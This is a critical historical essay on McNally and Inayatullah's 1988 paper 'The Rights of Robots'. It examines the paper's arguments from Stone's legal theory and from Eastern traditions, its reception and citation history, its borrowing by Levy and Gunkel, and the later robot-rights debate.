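# How robot ethics received "The Rights of Robots" (1988)

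## What the 1988 paper argued, and what had been said before it

The question of robot rights is whether robots, or artificial intelligence (AI) systems more generally, can or should hold moral or legal rights. By the 1980s a handful of philosophers and lawyers had written about it, most of them only once. In 1988 Phil McNally and Sohail Inayatullah, two planners in the Hawaii state courts, published *The Rights of Robots* in *Futures*, a journal of futures studies, which examines possible futures to help planners and institutions. They argued that there was a "strong possibility that within the next 25 to 50 years robots will have 'rights.'" They used "robot" to mean any thinking machine in a self-propelled body. Later writers on the moral status of machines listed the paper among the earliest works on the subject.

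Quotations here follow the text on Inayatullah's website, Metafuture, where the paper is titled *Technology, Culture and Law in the 21st Century*. That text differs in places from the journal version. For example, the authors describe facing "constant ridicule" in the website text but "constant cynicism" in the printed version, as Jamie Harris (2022) quotes it in *The History of AI Rights Research*. The website text is probably an earlier draft, since one of its notes lists an article as forthcoming in 1987.

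### A court system with futures researchers

McNally and Inayatullah worked for the Hawaii Judiciary, the state's court system. In the 1970s its planning focused on immediate problems, and Inayatullah recalled in *Linking the Present and the Future in Judicial Bureaucracies* (1992) that planning conferences ended up debating matters such as parking. The courts' leaders were unhappy with this, and in 1979 they began a comprehensive planning project that led to a research programme on the future. The programme's staff forecast caseloads, studied how pending legislation would affect the courts and published a newsletter. They also looked for "emerging issues", a futures studies term for matters that could have large effects but that few decision makers notice. The emerging issues they presented to attorneys and administrators included the rights of robots, the secession of Hawaii and sentencing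 in the light of "natural brain drugs".

Inayatullah argued that courts could house futures research because judges with long terms are free to speculate, while elected politicians think only as far as the next election. But judges reason from past cases and futurists from what might be or ought to be, and he considered this contradiction the most serious obstacle the programme had met. A shift of power inside the courts pushed the research towards trends such as caseload growth, which helped to justify budgets.

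In 1988 Inayatullah and McNally called robot rights "an eventuality" and took on the burden of convincing readers of a range of dates. Inayatullah's position in 1992 was much weaker. He listed robot rights among the programme's issues of high impact but low probability, and said that forecasts are useful mainly for making the present look less natural. The 1988 paper's arguments have to support the stronger claim.

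### Discussions between 1964 and 1986

The philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote in 1964 that the "civil rights of robots" might become a problem much faster than anyone expected. Harris notes that Putnam was mainly interested in how to speak about human minds and used the robot as a borderline case. Robert Freitas (1985), in *The Legal Rights of Robots*, credited Putnam with being the first to address robot rights, but Harris found an earlier remark, from 1960, in which the philosopher Michael Scriven imagined societies for the prevention of cruelty to robots.

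Sustained legal discussion began later, with Sam Lehman-Wilzig's *Frankenstein Unbound* (1981), which also appeared in *Futures*. Lehman-Wilzig, a political scientist, asked which existing branches of law could deal with the harm that intelligent machines might do, above all crimes by "humanoids". Marshal Willick, a practising attorney, argued in *AI Magazine* in 1983 that the law would come to acknowledge computers as persons, citing slaves, children, corporations and the dead as precedents. Freitas, also a lawyer, wrote a lighter piece for *Student Lawyer*, which described robots as "inanimate property without rights or duties", so a robot that kills a man commits no murder. Freitas also noted that software can move from one body to another, so rights would belong more sensibly to the program than to the machine that runs it, a complication that McNally and Inayatullah would not discuss.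 In 1986 Michael LaChat turned to ethics and argued that it might be immoral to create a "personal AI" at all, using abortion as one comparison.

These writers seldom built on one another. Of the five, only Lehman-Wilzig appears in the notes to the website's text of the 1988 paper.

### Rights as conventions

McNally and Inayatullah started from *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), in which Christopher Stone, a law professor at the University of Southern California, proposed legal rights for forests, oceans and rivers. Stone wrote that any proposal to give rights to a new kind of entity is "bound to sound odd or frightening or laughable". He argued that people mistake a thing's lack of rights for a decree of nature, when it is a legal convention that supports some existing arrangement. He supported this with a history of earlier extensions of rights. In 1854, California's highest court held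 that Chinese witnesses could not testify against white men, on the ground that Chinese people were inferior by nature. In 1875, a Wisconsin court told a woman that her sex was by nature unfit to practice law. Chief Justice John Marshall marveled even at the corporation, which is now a "person" for many legal purposes.

McNally and Inayatullah also made an argument from political economy. They argued that capitalism needs someone or something to exploit, and that exploiters must first come to see the exploited as "other" and as less than human. In their view, this was why women, workers, colonised peoples and nature had been denied rights, and they thought robots were in the same position.

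The history shows that sounding absurd is no evidence against a proposal. It does not show that the proposal will succeed, since a list of past extensions contains only the successes. "The Rights of Robots" also does not mention a circular problem that Stone had described. People resist giving a thing rights until they can value it for itself, yet they find it hard to value it for itself until it has rights. McNally and Inayatullah expected perceptions to change and rights to follow. If Stone is right, some of the rights would have to come before the change in perception was complete.

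Stone had named "humanoids, computers" in a footnote among the things to which readers might extend the analysis. But Gary Varner (1987), in *Do Species Have Standing?*, reported that Stone had in effect withdrawn the proposal of legal rights for natural objects and now favoured a weaker status, which Stone called legal "considerateness". Stone had been under pressure from philosophers such as Joel Feinberg and H. J. McCloskey, who held that only a being with interests can have rights. Varner thought the retreat unnecessary. In a 1987 book that Harris quotes, Stone used AI as an example of an entity that has no feelings or interests except in a metaphorical sense, though a guardian might still speak for it. McNally and Inayatullah cite only a 1974 edition of the original argument and do not discuss interests, which are surely the hard question for a robot.

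### Traditions that do not stop at humans

Stone's history is a Western one, and McNally and Inayatullah thought that the West had limited rights to an unusually narrow group. Inayatullah was born in Pakistan and educated in Malaysia and Hawaii, according to a profile on Metafuture, *Metaphors and the Future* (1995), and the paper quickly covers a wide range of other traditions. Its account of Native American thought relies on one book by Jamake Highwater, whom McNally and Inayatullah introduce as an American Indian. They take from it the idea of a collective that includes rocks, trees and animals as well as the tribe. Their account of China relies on the legal writer Clarence Morris, who held that Chinese scholars ranked harmony with the cosmic order above enacted law. Morris also wanted nature to be a party to lawsuits, represented by guardians as children are. McNally and Inayatullah say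 that Buddhism warns against treating humans as sole heirs of the planet, but concede that neither the Buddha nor any disciple worked out rights for robots.

"The Rights of Robots" drew its most direct support from P. R. Sarkar, an Indian philosopher and mystic. Sarkar's neo-humanism asks people to look beyond nation, religion and class and to count animals and plants as participants in economic decisions. It rests on the doctrine that mind is in all things, most developed in humans, then animals, then plants, and least in rocks, and that mind seeks vehicles for expressing itself. A sufficiently subtle machine could therefore become a better carrier of mind, as the brain is, and Sarkar forecast that technology would one day have mind in it. The doctrine still gives human life special worth, so it does not make all beings equal.

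From these sources McNally and Inayatullah concluded that animals, plants and robots should have rights "not because they are like humans" but because of what they are in themselves. Taken strictly, this conclusion is broader than they needed, since it would give rights to a factory arm of 1988 and make it irrelevant whether machines ever learn to think. Sarkar's gradations would restore the distinction between the factory arm and a thinking machine, but only for a reader who accepts his metaphysics. McNally and Inayatullah did not rely on this argument alone, and went on to argue that machines would become very much like humans.

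### From seeming alive to having rights

Nearly all the evidence for that likeness comes from Lehman-Wilzig. McNally and Inayatullah reproduce a long list of powers that machines had shown, or that theorists had proved possible: imitating any other machine, exploring their surroundings, learning from mistakes, seeking purposes, and reproducing and repairing themselves. They add six criteria that the mathematician John Kemeny had used to distinguish living from inanimate matter: metabolism, locomotion, reproducibility, individuality, intelligence and a "natural" composition. Machines supposedly meet all six. It is not obvious how an artifact can have a "natural" composition, although they expected computers with "biochips", circuits that researchers would grow from living bacteria.

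"The Rights of Robots" relies heavily on Lehman-Wilzig's article. Of the 62 notes to the website's text, 22 refer to that article or to works quoted from it. "The Rights of Robots" therefore quotes John von Neumann, Norbert Wiener and other pioneers of computing at second hand, and any overstatement in Lehman-Wilzig's article carries over into it.

"The Rights of Robots" considers objections to its case. A religious critic will say that God gives souls to humans and not to robots. A humanist will say that life is flesh and blood, and that B. F. Skinner's pigeons, trained to knock a ping-pong ball back and forth, were not really playing ping-pong. McNally and Inayatullah do not try to refute either critic. They predict that such arguments may lose their instinctive force as people live with robots and redraw the line between "us and them", as they have done with pets. Their example is ELIZA,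 a 1960s program with which Joseph Weizenbaum parodied a psychotherapist, and which some users believed understood them. McNally and Inayatullah say that computers of this kind "are not thinking", so their argument rests on what users believe about the machine.

Put in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. Who holds rights is a matter of convention, and societies have extended rights before.
2. Machines will come to move, learn and respond much as people do.
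3. People who live with such machines will perceive them as alive.
4. Societies give rights to what they perceive as alive.
5. So robots will have rights.

The weak point is step 4, which "The Rights of Robots" never defends. The paper comes closest when it says that perceptions may change so far that robots "may have legal rights", but that supports only a "may", and elsewhere the paper says that robots will have them. Stone's own cases show that being seen as alive is neither sufficient nor necessary for having rights. The Wisconsin judges of 1875 denied rights to women, and slaveholders denied them to slaves, without doubting that either were alive. Corporations, municipalities and ships have had legal standing of their own, though nobody supposed they were alive. Lehman-Wilzig (2007) made the related point that the ancients could see that the people they ranked below themselves did not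 differ from them physically, and withheld rights because they believed those people intellectually or morally inferior.

### What it would take to hold a legal right

McNally and Inayatullah were more exact about what a legal right is, and here again they followed Stone. As a minimum, some public body must be prepared to review actions that go against the supposed right. For a thing to be a holder of legal rights, three further conditions must hold:

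1. It can bring a legal action at its own behest.
2. A court that decides on relief must take injury to it into account.
3. The relief benefits it.

Stone explained the test with two imaginary societies that permit slavery, and McNally and Inayatullah repeat the contrast. In the first, if someone beats a slave, the master can sue for the slave's lost market value and keep the money. In the second, the slave can sue, the court measures the damages by the slave's pain and suffering, and the slave receives them. Both societies discourage the beating of slaves to some degree, but the slave has a legal right only in the second. Because that slave is still owned, legal rights in Stone's sense are compatible with being property, and the 1988 forecast could in principle come true even if people go on buying and selling robots.

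The same test applies to a damaged robot. The authors wrote that harm to a robot was then like harm to a car, and the owner would sue for it. For the robot to hold a right, a guardian would have to sue in its name, as guardians do for children, and the damages would have to go to the robot. The robot may be unable to speak in court, but that is no obstacle, since corporations and infants cannot do so either.

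It is harder to take injury to the robot itself into account. Stone could separate the injury to a river from the injury to the people beside it. A polluter might do $10,000 of damage a year to a stream while the landowners who sue have lost only $3,000, and if stopping costs more than $3,000, the polluter may prefer to pay and carry on. For an ordinary robot the two sums are the same, because making the robot whole costs what the owner has lost. They differ only if the robot has suffered or has a worth beyond its price. McNally and Inayatullah seem to have sensed this, for they imagine an attorney who argues that a robot is not a car, since it talks, is loved and "loves". But a court could not use the test to decide whether the attorney is right, because the test defines what having a right consists in without settling who should have one.

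### How rights emerge

"The Rights of Robots" drew on the work of Neal Milner, a political scientist at the University of Hawaii, to explain how a change in perception could lead to a change in law. Milner had derived a sequence of stages from studies of the rights of groups including children, women and disabled people. First comes imagery that presents the future rights-holder as rational, and then an ideology that justifies the new image. Next, authority patterns change in the institutions that control the group. Social networks then form between the group, its lawyers and intermediaries. The group gains access to legal representation, representation becomes routine, and finally the government itself represents the new rights-holders.

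McNally and Inayatullah fit robots into the earlier stages. Scientists, science fiction writers, philosophers "and perhaps even futurists" would supply the ideology. Conflict would break out among the institutions that control robots, though McNally and Inayatullah could not tell whether these would be universities, manufacturers or the military. Support groups would form and include leading scientists. They added almost nothing about legal representation. They expected the opening stage to be the hardest, because the West attributes rationality only to self-directed adult individuals.

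This account is better than the appeal to perception alone because it includes the organised people who turn an image into a right, but it has little support. "The Rights of Robots" took it from a 1980 grant proposal to the National Science Foundation and calls the result "just a general model". The model describes how successful groups won their rights, and most of those groups could take part in their own campaigns.

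### Six legal categories

McNally and Inayatullah argued that until robots gained rights, courts would have to decide cases involving them under existing law. They adopted six possible models from Lehman-Wilzig: product liability, dangerous animals, slavery, diminished capacity, children and agency.

Product liability would apply as long as people regarded robots as complex machines. Manufacturers, importers, retailers, repairers and inspectors could all be liable for a robot guard that shot an intruder. Once robots moved about by themselves, the law of dangerous animals might fit better. In practice this would change little about who pays, but Lehman-Wilzig thought it was the critical step. In his view, a court that compares a machine to an animal has credited the machine with something like consciousness, and movement towards the "higher" categories would then be inevitable. That is a bold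 claim, because courts can borrow a rule for a limited purpose without accepting the assumptions behind it.

"The Rights of Robots" presented slavery as the most likely model for how robots would be treated, given how nations, races and sexes had dominated one another. Robots would then have no legal status, like a slave, for whom only the master can sue. The authors thought diminished capacity, the category for people who only partly understand what they do, was a poor fit because robots would probably be the most intelligent beings around and would be weak only in moral judgment. They preferred to compare a robot to a child, a "whiz kid" with much brain power and little wisdom. Lehman-Wilzig (2007) pointed out that European children gained protection over the centuries partly by losing rights, such as the right to work for a living. A robot in the position of a child might therefore end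 up with more protection and fewer rights, a consequence the authors did not draw.

Agency law governs people who act on another's behalf. Lehman-Wilzig thought it tailor-made for robots because an agent needs no legal capacity, so even a slave or an infant can act for a principal. McNally and Inayatullah agreed in part, but they doubted that any existing category would survive the coming changes in law and technology, and acknowledged that robots might need entirely new principles.

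Lehman-Wilzig had collected these categories for a different purpose, to examine what robots might do to people. Harris found no expressed moral concern for the machines in the 1981 article. Rules about who is liable for a robot's damage do not by themselves establish what anyone owes the robot. McNally and Inayatullah connect the two through the arguments they expect manufacturers and owners to make in court. A manufacturer facing a large claim will argue that the robot is alive, has reprogrammed itself and should bear the damages. An owner will plead that the robot understood what it was doing. If a court accepts that plea, they reason, the robot can go on to bring a case of its own.

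### Respect for nature or the needs of capital

This route to rights does not depend on harmony with nature, and it is consistent with the bleakest passage in the paper. Early on, McNally and Inayatullah write that robots will gain rights only if this leads to "the further strengthening of the capitalist system". They call this unfortunate. They add that robots would most likely gain rights in a crisis, when anarchy and legal unpredictability threatened the system, and that AI and robotics might themselves cause the crisis.

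Yet the paper's opening and closing are hopeful. They present rights for robots as part of a "holistic extension of rights to all things in nature", which brings a new sense of obligation towards animals, trees and oceans. The capitalist and ecological claims can be partly reconciled by reading the first as a forecast and the second as a wish. But the paper also describes a causal link between robot rights and respect for nature, and it does so in both directions. The introduction says that rights for robots may promote a new appreciation of nature. Some pages later, the paper says that people must respect the right of all things to exist before they can understand the legal position of things they have made.

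The claim that robots will gain rights only when that serves capital is hard to reconcile with either version. If it is correct, respect for rivers and forests is not needed first and is unlikely to follow, and the rights would probably be the ones that suited manufacturers and insurers. McNally and Inayatullah do not say which account they would give up. Milner's stages do not resolve the conflict, because they allow the justifying ideologies to come from agents of social control as well as from the potential rights-holders or their representatives.

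## Ridicule and scattered citations, 1988 to 2010

McNally and Inayatullah wrote that people in government often questioned the credibility of an agency that paid for research on robot rights. Many futurists, especially those concerned with the environment, also disliked the research. They assumed that the two planners had overlooked how robots might destroy jobs and strengthen world capitalism.

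In *The Rights of Your Robots*, his contribution to a volume on human rights in East Asia, Inayatullah (1998) wrote that people had ridiculed "The Rights of Robots" more than any of his other work. Pakistani colleagues had mocked him for worrying about robots when they themselves lacked human rights, economic rights and rights to their own language and culture. They had only the "right to be brutalized by our leaders" and by Western powers. Other people avoided discussing the future with him in case he raised the subject again. Hazel Henderson, a futurist and critic of conventional economics, was happy to join an internet discussion list as long as nobody discussed the rights of robots.

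### Inayatullah's reply

Inayatullah considered several reasons for the anger. One came from James Dator, a futurist at the University of Hawaii, who held that useful statements about the future ought to sound ridiculous. But sounding ridiculous does not show that a statement is useful, since most ridiculous statements about the future are useless. Inayatullah also suggested that people think of rights as zero-sum, so that any gain for robots must be a loss for someone else.

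Inayatullah replied mainly that he and McNally did believe robots would have rights, but had written the paper more to make Stone's point that rights "are not decreed by nature". In 1988 they had introduced it somewhat differently, as a forecast. Inayatullah had expressed doubts in 1992, but he now wrote that robots will have legal rights one day, "to be sure!"

The reply shows that he was not indifferent to people without rights, but it does not answer his colleagues' objection, which was about priorities. People who blame their leaders and Western powers for their condition do not need the example of robots to see that it is not natural. Stone had already made the same point using women and Chinese witnesses, examples that nobody could call trivial.

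Inayatullah also argued that denying robots rights is an "exemplar" of how people treat other humans, animals and civilisations. In his view, robots, like children and future generations, lack adequate representation, and people consider them less alive and less important. But this comparison assumes that people are wrong to exclude robots, and no robot of 1998 suffered from having no rights the way a street child does.

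The point about zero-sum thinking is stronger, because a right not to be beaten does not run out when more people hold it. But judges' time and political attention are limited. McNally and Inayatullah had also predicted that robots would gain rights only if this strengthened capitalism, so Inayatullah's colleagues could reasonably expect such rights to serve the robots' owners. Inayatullah asked whether there could be an "ecology of rights" in which each extension strengthens the others, but he did not show that there could.

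In his best answer, which has little to do with robots, he called for a world government that would guarantee rights to language, religion and purchasing power. These are close to the rights his colleagues said they lacked. He expected people to win them through struggle, not "polite conferences", and cited past revolts by peasants, workers, women and colonised peoples. Nearly all the groups he listed revolted on their own behalf. The exception is nature, because Green movements carried out its revolt against industrialism, and robots would also need others to act for them.

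### The first users

The earliest citation that Harris lists is by Dator, an associate of Inayatullah, who cited the paper in a 1990 review of recent work on future social and technological developments. Dator and Inayatullah went on citing it in other publications. The next writer on Harris's list published in 2001. By then a website run by the inventor Ray Kurzweil carried both the 1988 paper and the 1998 essay, although Kurzweil's 1999 book on intelligent machines had mentioned neither McNally nor Inayatullah. The free copies seem to have helped the texts get cited, because several later writers gave web addresses for one or the other.

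Frank Sudia, a lawyer who had helped develop technical and legal standards for digital signatures, used "The Rights of Robots" in *A Jurisprudence of Artilects* (2001), which proposed a way to give legal status to "artilects", or artificial intellects. He reasoned from the corporation, which the US Supreme Court had treated as a person in 1886. An artilect's owners would first place it inside a company, with human officers to supervise it. As the artilect became more competent, the officers would have less to do, and their salaries would look like waste. A legislature, perhaps in a tax haven that wanted the fees, would then allow the artilect to serve as the company's sole officer and director, and the artilect would inherit the company's rights. Sudia thought the main obstacles would be reliability and insurance.

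This shows how robots could gain rights when it suited capital, as "The Rights of Robots" claimed they would. Sudia's artilect could pass Stone's test through its company, which can sue for damage to the artilect, its main asset, and keep the money. Sudia also expected artilects to have "elite professional and corporate sponsors", an advantage over other minorities seeking recognition.

But Sudia does not seem to have taken the mechanism from McNally and Inayatullah. His 2001 draft lists their paper as one of two selected references but does not discuss it. His debt to Inayatullah is clearer in the 2004 version of *A Jurisprudence of Artilects*, where he suggested that Asian societies could be the first to recognise artilects. As support, he quoted a personal message in which Inayatullah said that in Vedic, Tantric and Buddhist thought, everything has life and mind, including robots. Sudia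 also thanked Inayatullah and Dator for comments. The article did not appear in a law review either. The *Journal of Futures Studies* had published it in November 2001 (vol. 6, no. 2) as a symposium piece with a review by Kane Oliver, so this legal use of "The Rights of Robots" stayed within futures studies.

Other readers were interested in simulated beings. In 2005 Kim's *Making Right(s) Decision* examined online forums for The Sims, a video game in which players run the lives of simulated people. Kim had at first found robot rights "far-fetched" because people had not taken enough care of human rights, a complaint the Pakistani colleagues had also made, but came to think the subject could be useful in moral education. On the forums, players exchanged ways of killing their characters, such as putting them in a swimming pool and deleting the ladders. Kim found that players of a sequel, which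 gave the characters memories, genetics and old age, more often had moral qualms about killing them.

This is some support for the 1988 prediction that people would come to see lifelike machines as alive, but weak support for the further step to rights. One player refused to kill characters who represented family members and close friends, which suggests concern for those people rather than for the simulations. Kim also reported research by Batya Friedman and colleagues on online discussions of AIBO, a robot dog. The participants were attached to AIBO but seldom thought it had moral standing.

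Kim quoted Inayatullah carelessly. The first and last sentences of one passage that Kim quotes as coming from the 1998 essay are from the 1988 paper, and only the middle is from the essay. Kim also reports, as Inayatullah's general view, that rights are a "stock of symbols for the state to use against others". Inayatullah wrote this about leaders who exploit a people's past traumas to deny rights to others, such as Slobodan Milošević in Yugoslavia. Kim uses the remark to introduce a proposal to replace the language of rights with a language of needs, which Inayatullah had not made. Harris reports that Kim and Petrina (2006) and Jenkins (2006) also cited the 1988 paper when they discussed the moral consideration of simulations.

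### Levy's wording in 2005

David Levy, a chess master who wrote about artificial intelligence, published a chapter on robot rights in 2005. Part of it closely resembles the 1988 paper.

| McNally and Inayatullah, 1988 | Levy, 2005 |
|---|---|
| "at present the notion of robots with rights is unthinkable" | "To many people the notion of robots having rights is unthinkable" |
| "whether one argues from" | "irrespective of whether one speaks from" |
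| "everything is alive" or "only man is alive" | "everything is alive" or "only man is alive" |
| "Yet as Christopher Stone argues" | "Yet as Christopher Stone argues" |
| each extension of rights was "a bit unthinkable" | each extension of rights was "to some extent, unthinkable" |
| the Hawaii Judiciary "has developed" a "futures research component" | the Hawaii judiciary "has developed" a "Futures Research" component |

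Levy almost certainly worked from McNally and Inayatullah's paper or from a text that copied it. He could have found Stone's remark in Stone's own article, but the contrast between the two perspectives is McNally and Inayatullah's, and Levy, like them, puts it just before Stone's remark. In this passage he names Stone and the Hawaii judiciary, but neither McNally nor Inayatullah.

Levy's small changes lose a little of the original meaning. He dropped the labels "Eastern" and "Western", which McNally and Inayatullah had given to the first and second perspectives, so a reader cannot tell who holds them. He also replaced "at present" with "to many people", which removed the suggestion that the idea would become thinkable later. But he kept a flaw in the original. Shortly before the sentence Levy reworded, McNally and Inayatullah had said that the rights of technology are a "legitimate concern"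 from the Eastern perspective, because everything is alive. If so, it is hard to see why robot rights should be unthinkable from that perspective.

Levy cited the Hawaii research as evidence that robot rights deserve serious attention, and wrote that the state's judiciary had debated them. This makes the work sound more official than it was, since robot rights were only one of the emerging issues that the courts' planners had raised. David Gunkel later brought Levy's sentence to more readers by quoting it in *Robot Rights*.

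### One sentence in robot ethics

Apart from works by futurists, the first work on Harris's list of users that is specifically about robot rights is a 2010 article by the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh. He thought the usual arguments for robot rights set the threshold too high because they require properties, such as consciousness or sentience, that the robots of the time lacked. He proposed what became known as the relational approach, in which whether an entity deserves moral consideration depends on how people relate to it and how it appears to them, not on its inner properties.

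Coeckelbergh gave the 1988 paper one sentence, in a passage comparing robots with animals. He credited McNally and Inayatullah with putting the discussion in "a broader historical and cultural framework", but added that arguments of this kind always draw on features of the entity itself. That is fair to the part of the paper that relies on Sarkar, whose doctrine of mind is a claim about what things are, but not to the part about changing perceptions, which is close to Coeckelbergh's own proposal. He also recommended ecology and Eastern worldviews as resources for thinking about robots, without noting that McNally and Inayatullah had combined environmental thought with Eastern traditions 22 years earlier.

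Coeckelbergh also dated the paper to 1998, though the volume and page numbers he gave are those of McNally and Inayatullah's *The rights of robots* (1988). A reader who trusted his date would mistake one of the earliest works on the subject for a fairly recent one.

### The comparison with Solum

In 1992 Lawrence Solum, a law professor, published a law review essay on legal personhood for artificial intelligence. A legal person has rights and duties under the law, as humans and companies do. Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, and whether it should have the rights of a constitutional person for its own sake. Like McNally and Inayatullah, he drew on Stone, but he did not cite their paper or those of Lehman-Wilzig, Willick or Freitas. When Harris checked Google Scholar in 2021, Solum's essay had 628 citations, McNally and Inayatullah's paper had 82 and Lehman-Wilzig's had 78.

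Harris suggests that Solum benefited from his position in legal academia and from publishing in a mainstream, peer-reviewed law review. Peer review is unlikely to be the reason, because the University of the Sunshine Coast's research repository lists the 1988 paper as peer reviewed, while students edit most American law reviews. Readership probably mattered more, since lawyers read law reviews and seldom read *Futures*. Lehman-Wilzig and the two planners asked rather different questions in *Futures*, but their totals were only four citations apart.

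Being a lawyer was not enough to get an author widely cited. Willick was a practising attorney, but few people cited his article in *AI Magazine*. Curtis Karnow, another practising lawyer, proposed legal status for "electronic personalities" in 1994 and wrote about liability in 1996. Harris reports that Solum had about three times as many citations as Karnow's two articles together, and that Karnow's 1996 article had nearly three times as many as his 1994 one. This implies roughly 50 citations for the 1994 article, fewer than "The Rights of Robots" had. Karnow wrote after Solum, so an early date cannot explain the low number.

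Harris doubts it mattered much whether "rights of robots" sounded more remote than "legal personhood", because Lehman-Wilzig's wording was closer to Solum's and did not bring him more citations. The subject matter seems more important. Solum wrote about both personhood and liability, and later lawyers cited him on liability and intellectual property. McNally and Inayatullah discussed liability too, but Solum worked mostly from court rulings, while they took their categories from Lehman-Wilzig. A lawyer with a practical problem had little reason to cite them. Some of the neglect was probably deserved, since Solum answered legal and moral objections in detail, while McNally and Inayatullah mostly predicted that objections would lose their force.

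Solum's lead is much smaller among people who write about the moral consideration of machines. Harris searched the texts of 270 publications on that subject and found Solum's name in 27, Inayatullah's in 11 and Lehman-Wilzig's in 7. The counts are rough because Harris did not check the results by hand and some of the 11 may refer to Inayatullah's other essays. Solum leads Inayatullah by about two and a half to one in these publications, compared with nearly eight to one in the Google Scholar totals. Much of his Google Scholar lead therefore seems to come from writers interested in other legal questions.

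## Gunkel's Robot Rights and the writers who followed

David Gunkel, a communication scholar at Northern Illinois University, wrote about the moral standing of machines in *The Machine Question* (2012) and *Robot Rights* (2018). Harris and Anthis (2021) reviewed the literature in *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* and found only one book wholly about the subject, *Robot Rights*. Joshua Gellers's *Rights for Robots* came out soon afterwards, and John-Stewart Gordon's *The Robot Rights Manifesto* followed in 2026. Writers on the subject mention Gunkel far more often than they mention the two Hawaii planners. Harris searched 256 texts by other writers and found Gunkel's name in 73.

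### The "unthinkable" sentence

Gunkel's case for discussing robot rights starts from a sentence that goes back to the 1988 paper. In *The Rights of Machines* (2014), he quoted David Levy's remark that many people find the notion of robots having rights "unthinkable", which Levy had adapted from McNally and Inayatullah. He quoted it again in *The Other Question* (2019), a set of lecture slides, and credited only Levy both times. The opening chapter of *Robot Rights* is titled "Thinking the Unthinkable", and a review on LSE Blogs reports that Gunkel admits the idea has remained unthinkable.

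In the slides Gunkel gives the word two meanings. People may be unable to think an idea because they lack the concepts for it. The instrumental theory, which holds that every technology is a tool for human ends, has no concept of a tool with rights. Or they may refuse to think about an idea because they consider it a waste of time. Gunkel's examples include the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who called machine consciousness and rights "fairy tale stuff", and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who called such speculation "distracting and irresponsible". Gunkel replies that avoiding a question this way looks more like protecting an orthodoxy than doing science.

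That reply is too hasty, because a person can have good reasons to work on something else without protecting any orthodoxy. Sharkey wanted an informed debate about the safety of domestic robots, and Floridi pointed to more pressing issues.

It is also unclear how many people find the idea unthinkable. Harris and Anthis scored authors from 1, for forceful opposition to moral consideration for machines, to 5, for forceful support. The average over 192 publications was 3.8, although computer scientists and engineers averaged only 2.6. But people who find a subject absurd seldom write about it, as Harris and Anthis acknowledge, so the average probably overstates support.

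McNally and Inayatullah had used the word to describe a stage that such ideas pass through. Levy's rewording lost that sense, so Gunkel read the sentence as a report of what many people think and set out to explain why they think it.

Gunkel also seems to have quoted a second passage from the 1988 paper and credited it to Stone. In *The Rights of Machines* he argues that human-centred criteria have often served to exclude human beings, and he quotes Stone as saying that "human history is the history of exclusion and power", followed by a list of excluded groups. The same sentences appear in the 1988 paper without quotation marks, just after McNally and Inayatullah say that Stone "reminds us of the obvious". Both lists have "slaves, woman", with an odd singular. The words are probably McNally and Inayatullah's own, though they may have copied Stone without marking it. If the words are theirs,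 Gunkel took them from the 1988 paper or from a text that drew on it.

*A Vindication of the Rights of Machines* (Gunkel, 2013), a short version of *The Machine Question*, does not list McNally or Inayatullah in its references. *Robot Rights* discusses why some early work went unread. Harris quotes the reasons it suggests for Freitas's 1985 article: the low status of a student magazine, confusion over the article's three titles, its form as an end note, and its publication well before robot ethics existed. Only the timing clearly applies to McNally and Inayatullah's paper as well.

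### Can robots have rights, and should they?

Gunkel organises the debate with a distinction from David Hume, who complained in 1740 that moral writers move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. Gunkel separates the question of whether robots can have rights, which concerns what robots are, from whether they should have rights, which concerns how people ought to treat them. Each question can be answered yes or no, which gives four positions. Harris and Anthis call Gunkel's survey of these positions in *Robot Rights* the most thorough review before their own.

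People who hold that robots cannot and should not have rights usually rely on the instrumental theory. Gunkel quotes Deborah Johnson, who wrote in 2006 that computer systems will always be products of human behaviour, institutions and decisions, however independently they act. He objects that studies of how people interact with robots contradict this view. But Johnson's claim is about where computers come from, and people's fondness for a robot does not refute it. Corporations are a better counterexample because they are products of human institutions yet have legal rights.

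Others hold that robots can, or soon will, have rights and should have them. Gunkel's example is the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who wrote in 2002 that the programs of the day were too primitive for their "morality (or otherwise)" to be a serious issue, but that it would become one with artificial general intelligence. The example fits loosely, since Goertzel seems to mean whether machines are moral, not whether they have rights. Gunkel objects that people who take this position put off the decision and derive what ought to be from what is. They could easily answer the second objection by adding an explicit moral premise, that anything with certain capacities deserves consideration. The argument would then be valid, though critics could still dispute the premise.

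Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, holds that robots could perhaps have rights but should not. She wrote in 2016 that it may be possible to build a machine that qualifies as a moral patient, but that this does not make it necessary or desirable. Gunkel thinks she is asking people to abstain from robot companions and legitimising a "Slavery 2.0". The charge of slavery is weak against someone who would not build machines that can be wronged, though it is strong against someone who would build them and then deny them rights.

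The last position is that robots should have some rights even if they lack the capacities that would normally justify rights. Kate Darling, who studies the law and ethics of robots, argued in 2012 that robots were far less complex than animals, but that people already reacted to some robots much as they react to animals. Gunkel objects that this position bases moral status on people's changeable feelings and protects robots only for those people's sake.

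McNally and Inayatullah fit best among those who think robots will be able to have rights and should have them. They acknowledged that the robots of 1988 could not suffer or feel fear, but expected that the robot of tomorrow would "undoubtedly" have many of the missing characteristics. Gunkel's complaint about putting off the decision also applies to them. But they were closer to Darling when they wrote about pets and about users who believed that the ELIZA program understood them.

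The main claim of the 1988 paper is a forecast, which neither position captures. According to Harris and Anthis, Bennett and Daly (2020) added a third question to Gunkel's two, asking whether robots will be granted rights. Someone could answer yes while believing that robots have no moral standing and ought to have no rights. McNally and Inayatullah predicted that robots would gain rights only when capitalism benefited, a prediction that does not depend on any moral claim about robots.

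Gunkel's "can" question is also hard to apply to McNally and Inayatullah. He asks whether robots are capable of being moral subjects, while they wrote mostly about legal rights in Stone's sense, which a legislature can give to anything on whose behalf a guardian can sue.

### Gunkel's relational approach

Gunkel rejects all four positions. In *A Vindication of the Rights of Machines* he writes that people usually argue for an excluded group by stating the criteria for moral standing and then showing that the group meets them. McNally and Inayatullah had argued this way when they measured robots against John Kemeny's six criteria of life.

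Gunkel thinks the procedure itself fails. Philosophers cannot agree on which property matters. Consciousness, the most popular candidate, has no accepted definition, and no one can observe it directly in another being. Simroid, a dental-training robot, cries out when students "hurt" it, but its cries do not show whether it feels anything. Gunkel adds that trying to prove a robot can suffer is ethically difficult, because engineers who succeeded would have built one that suffers.

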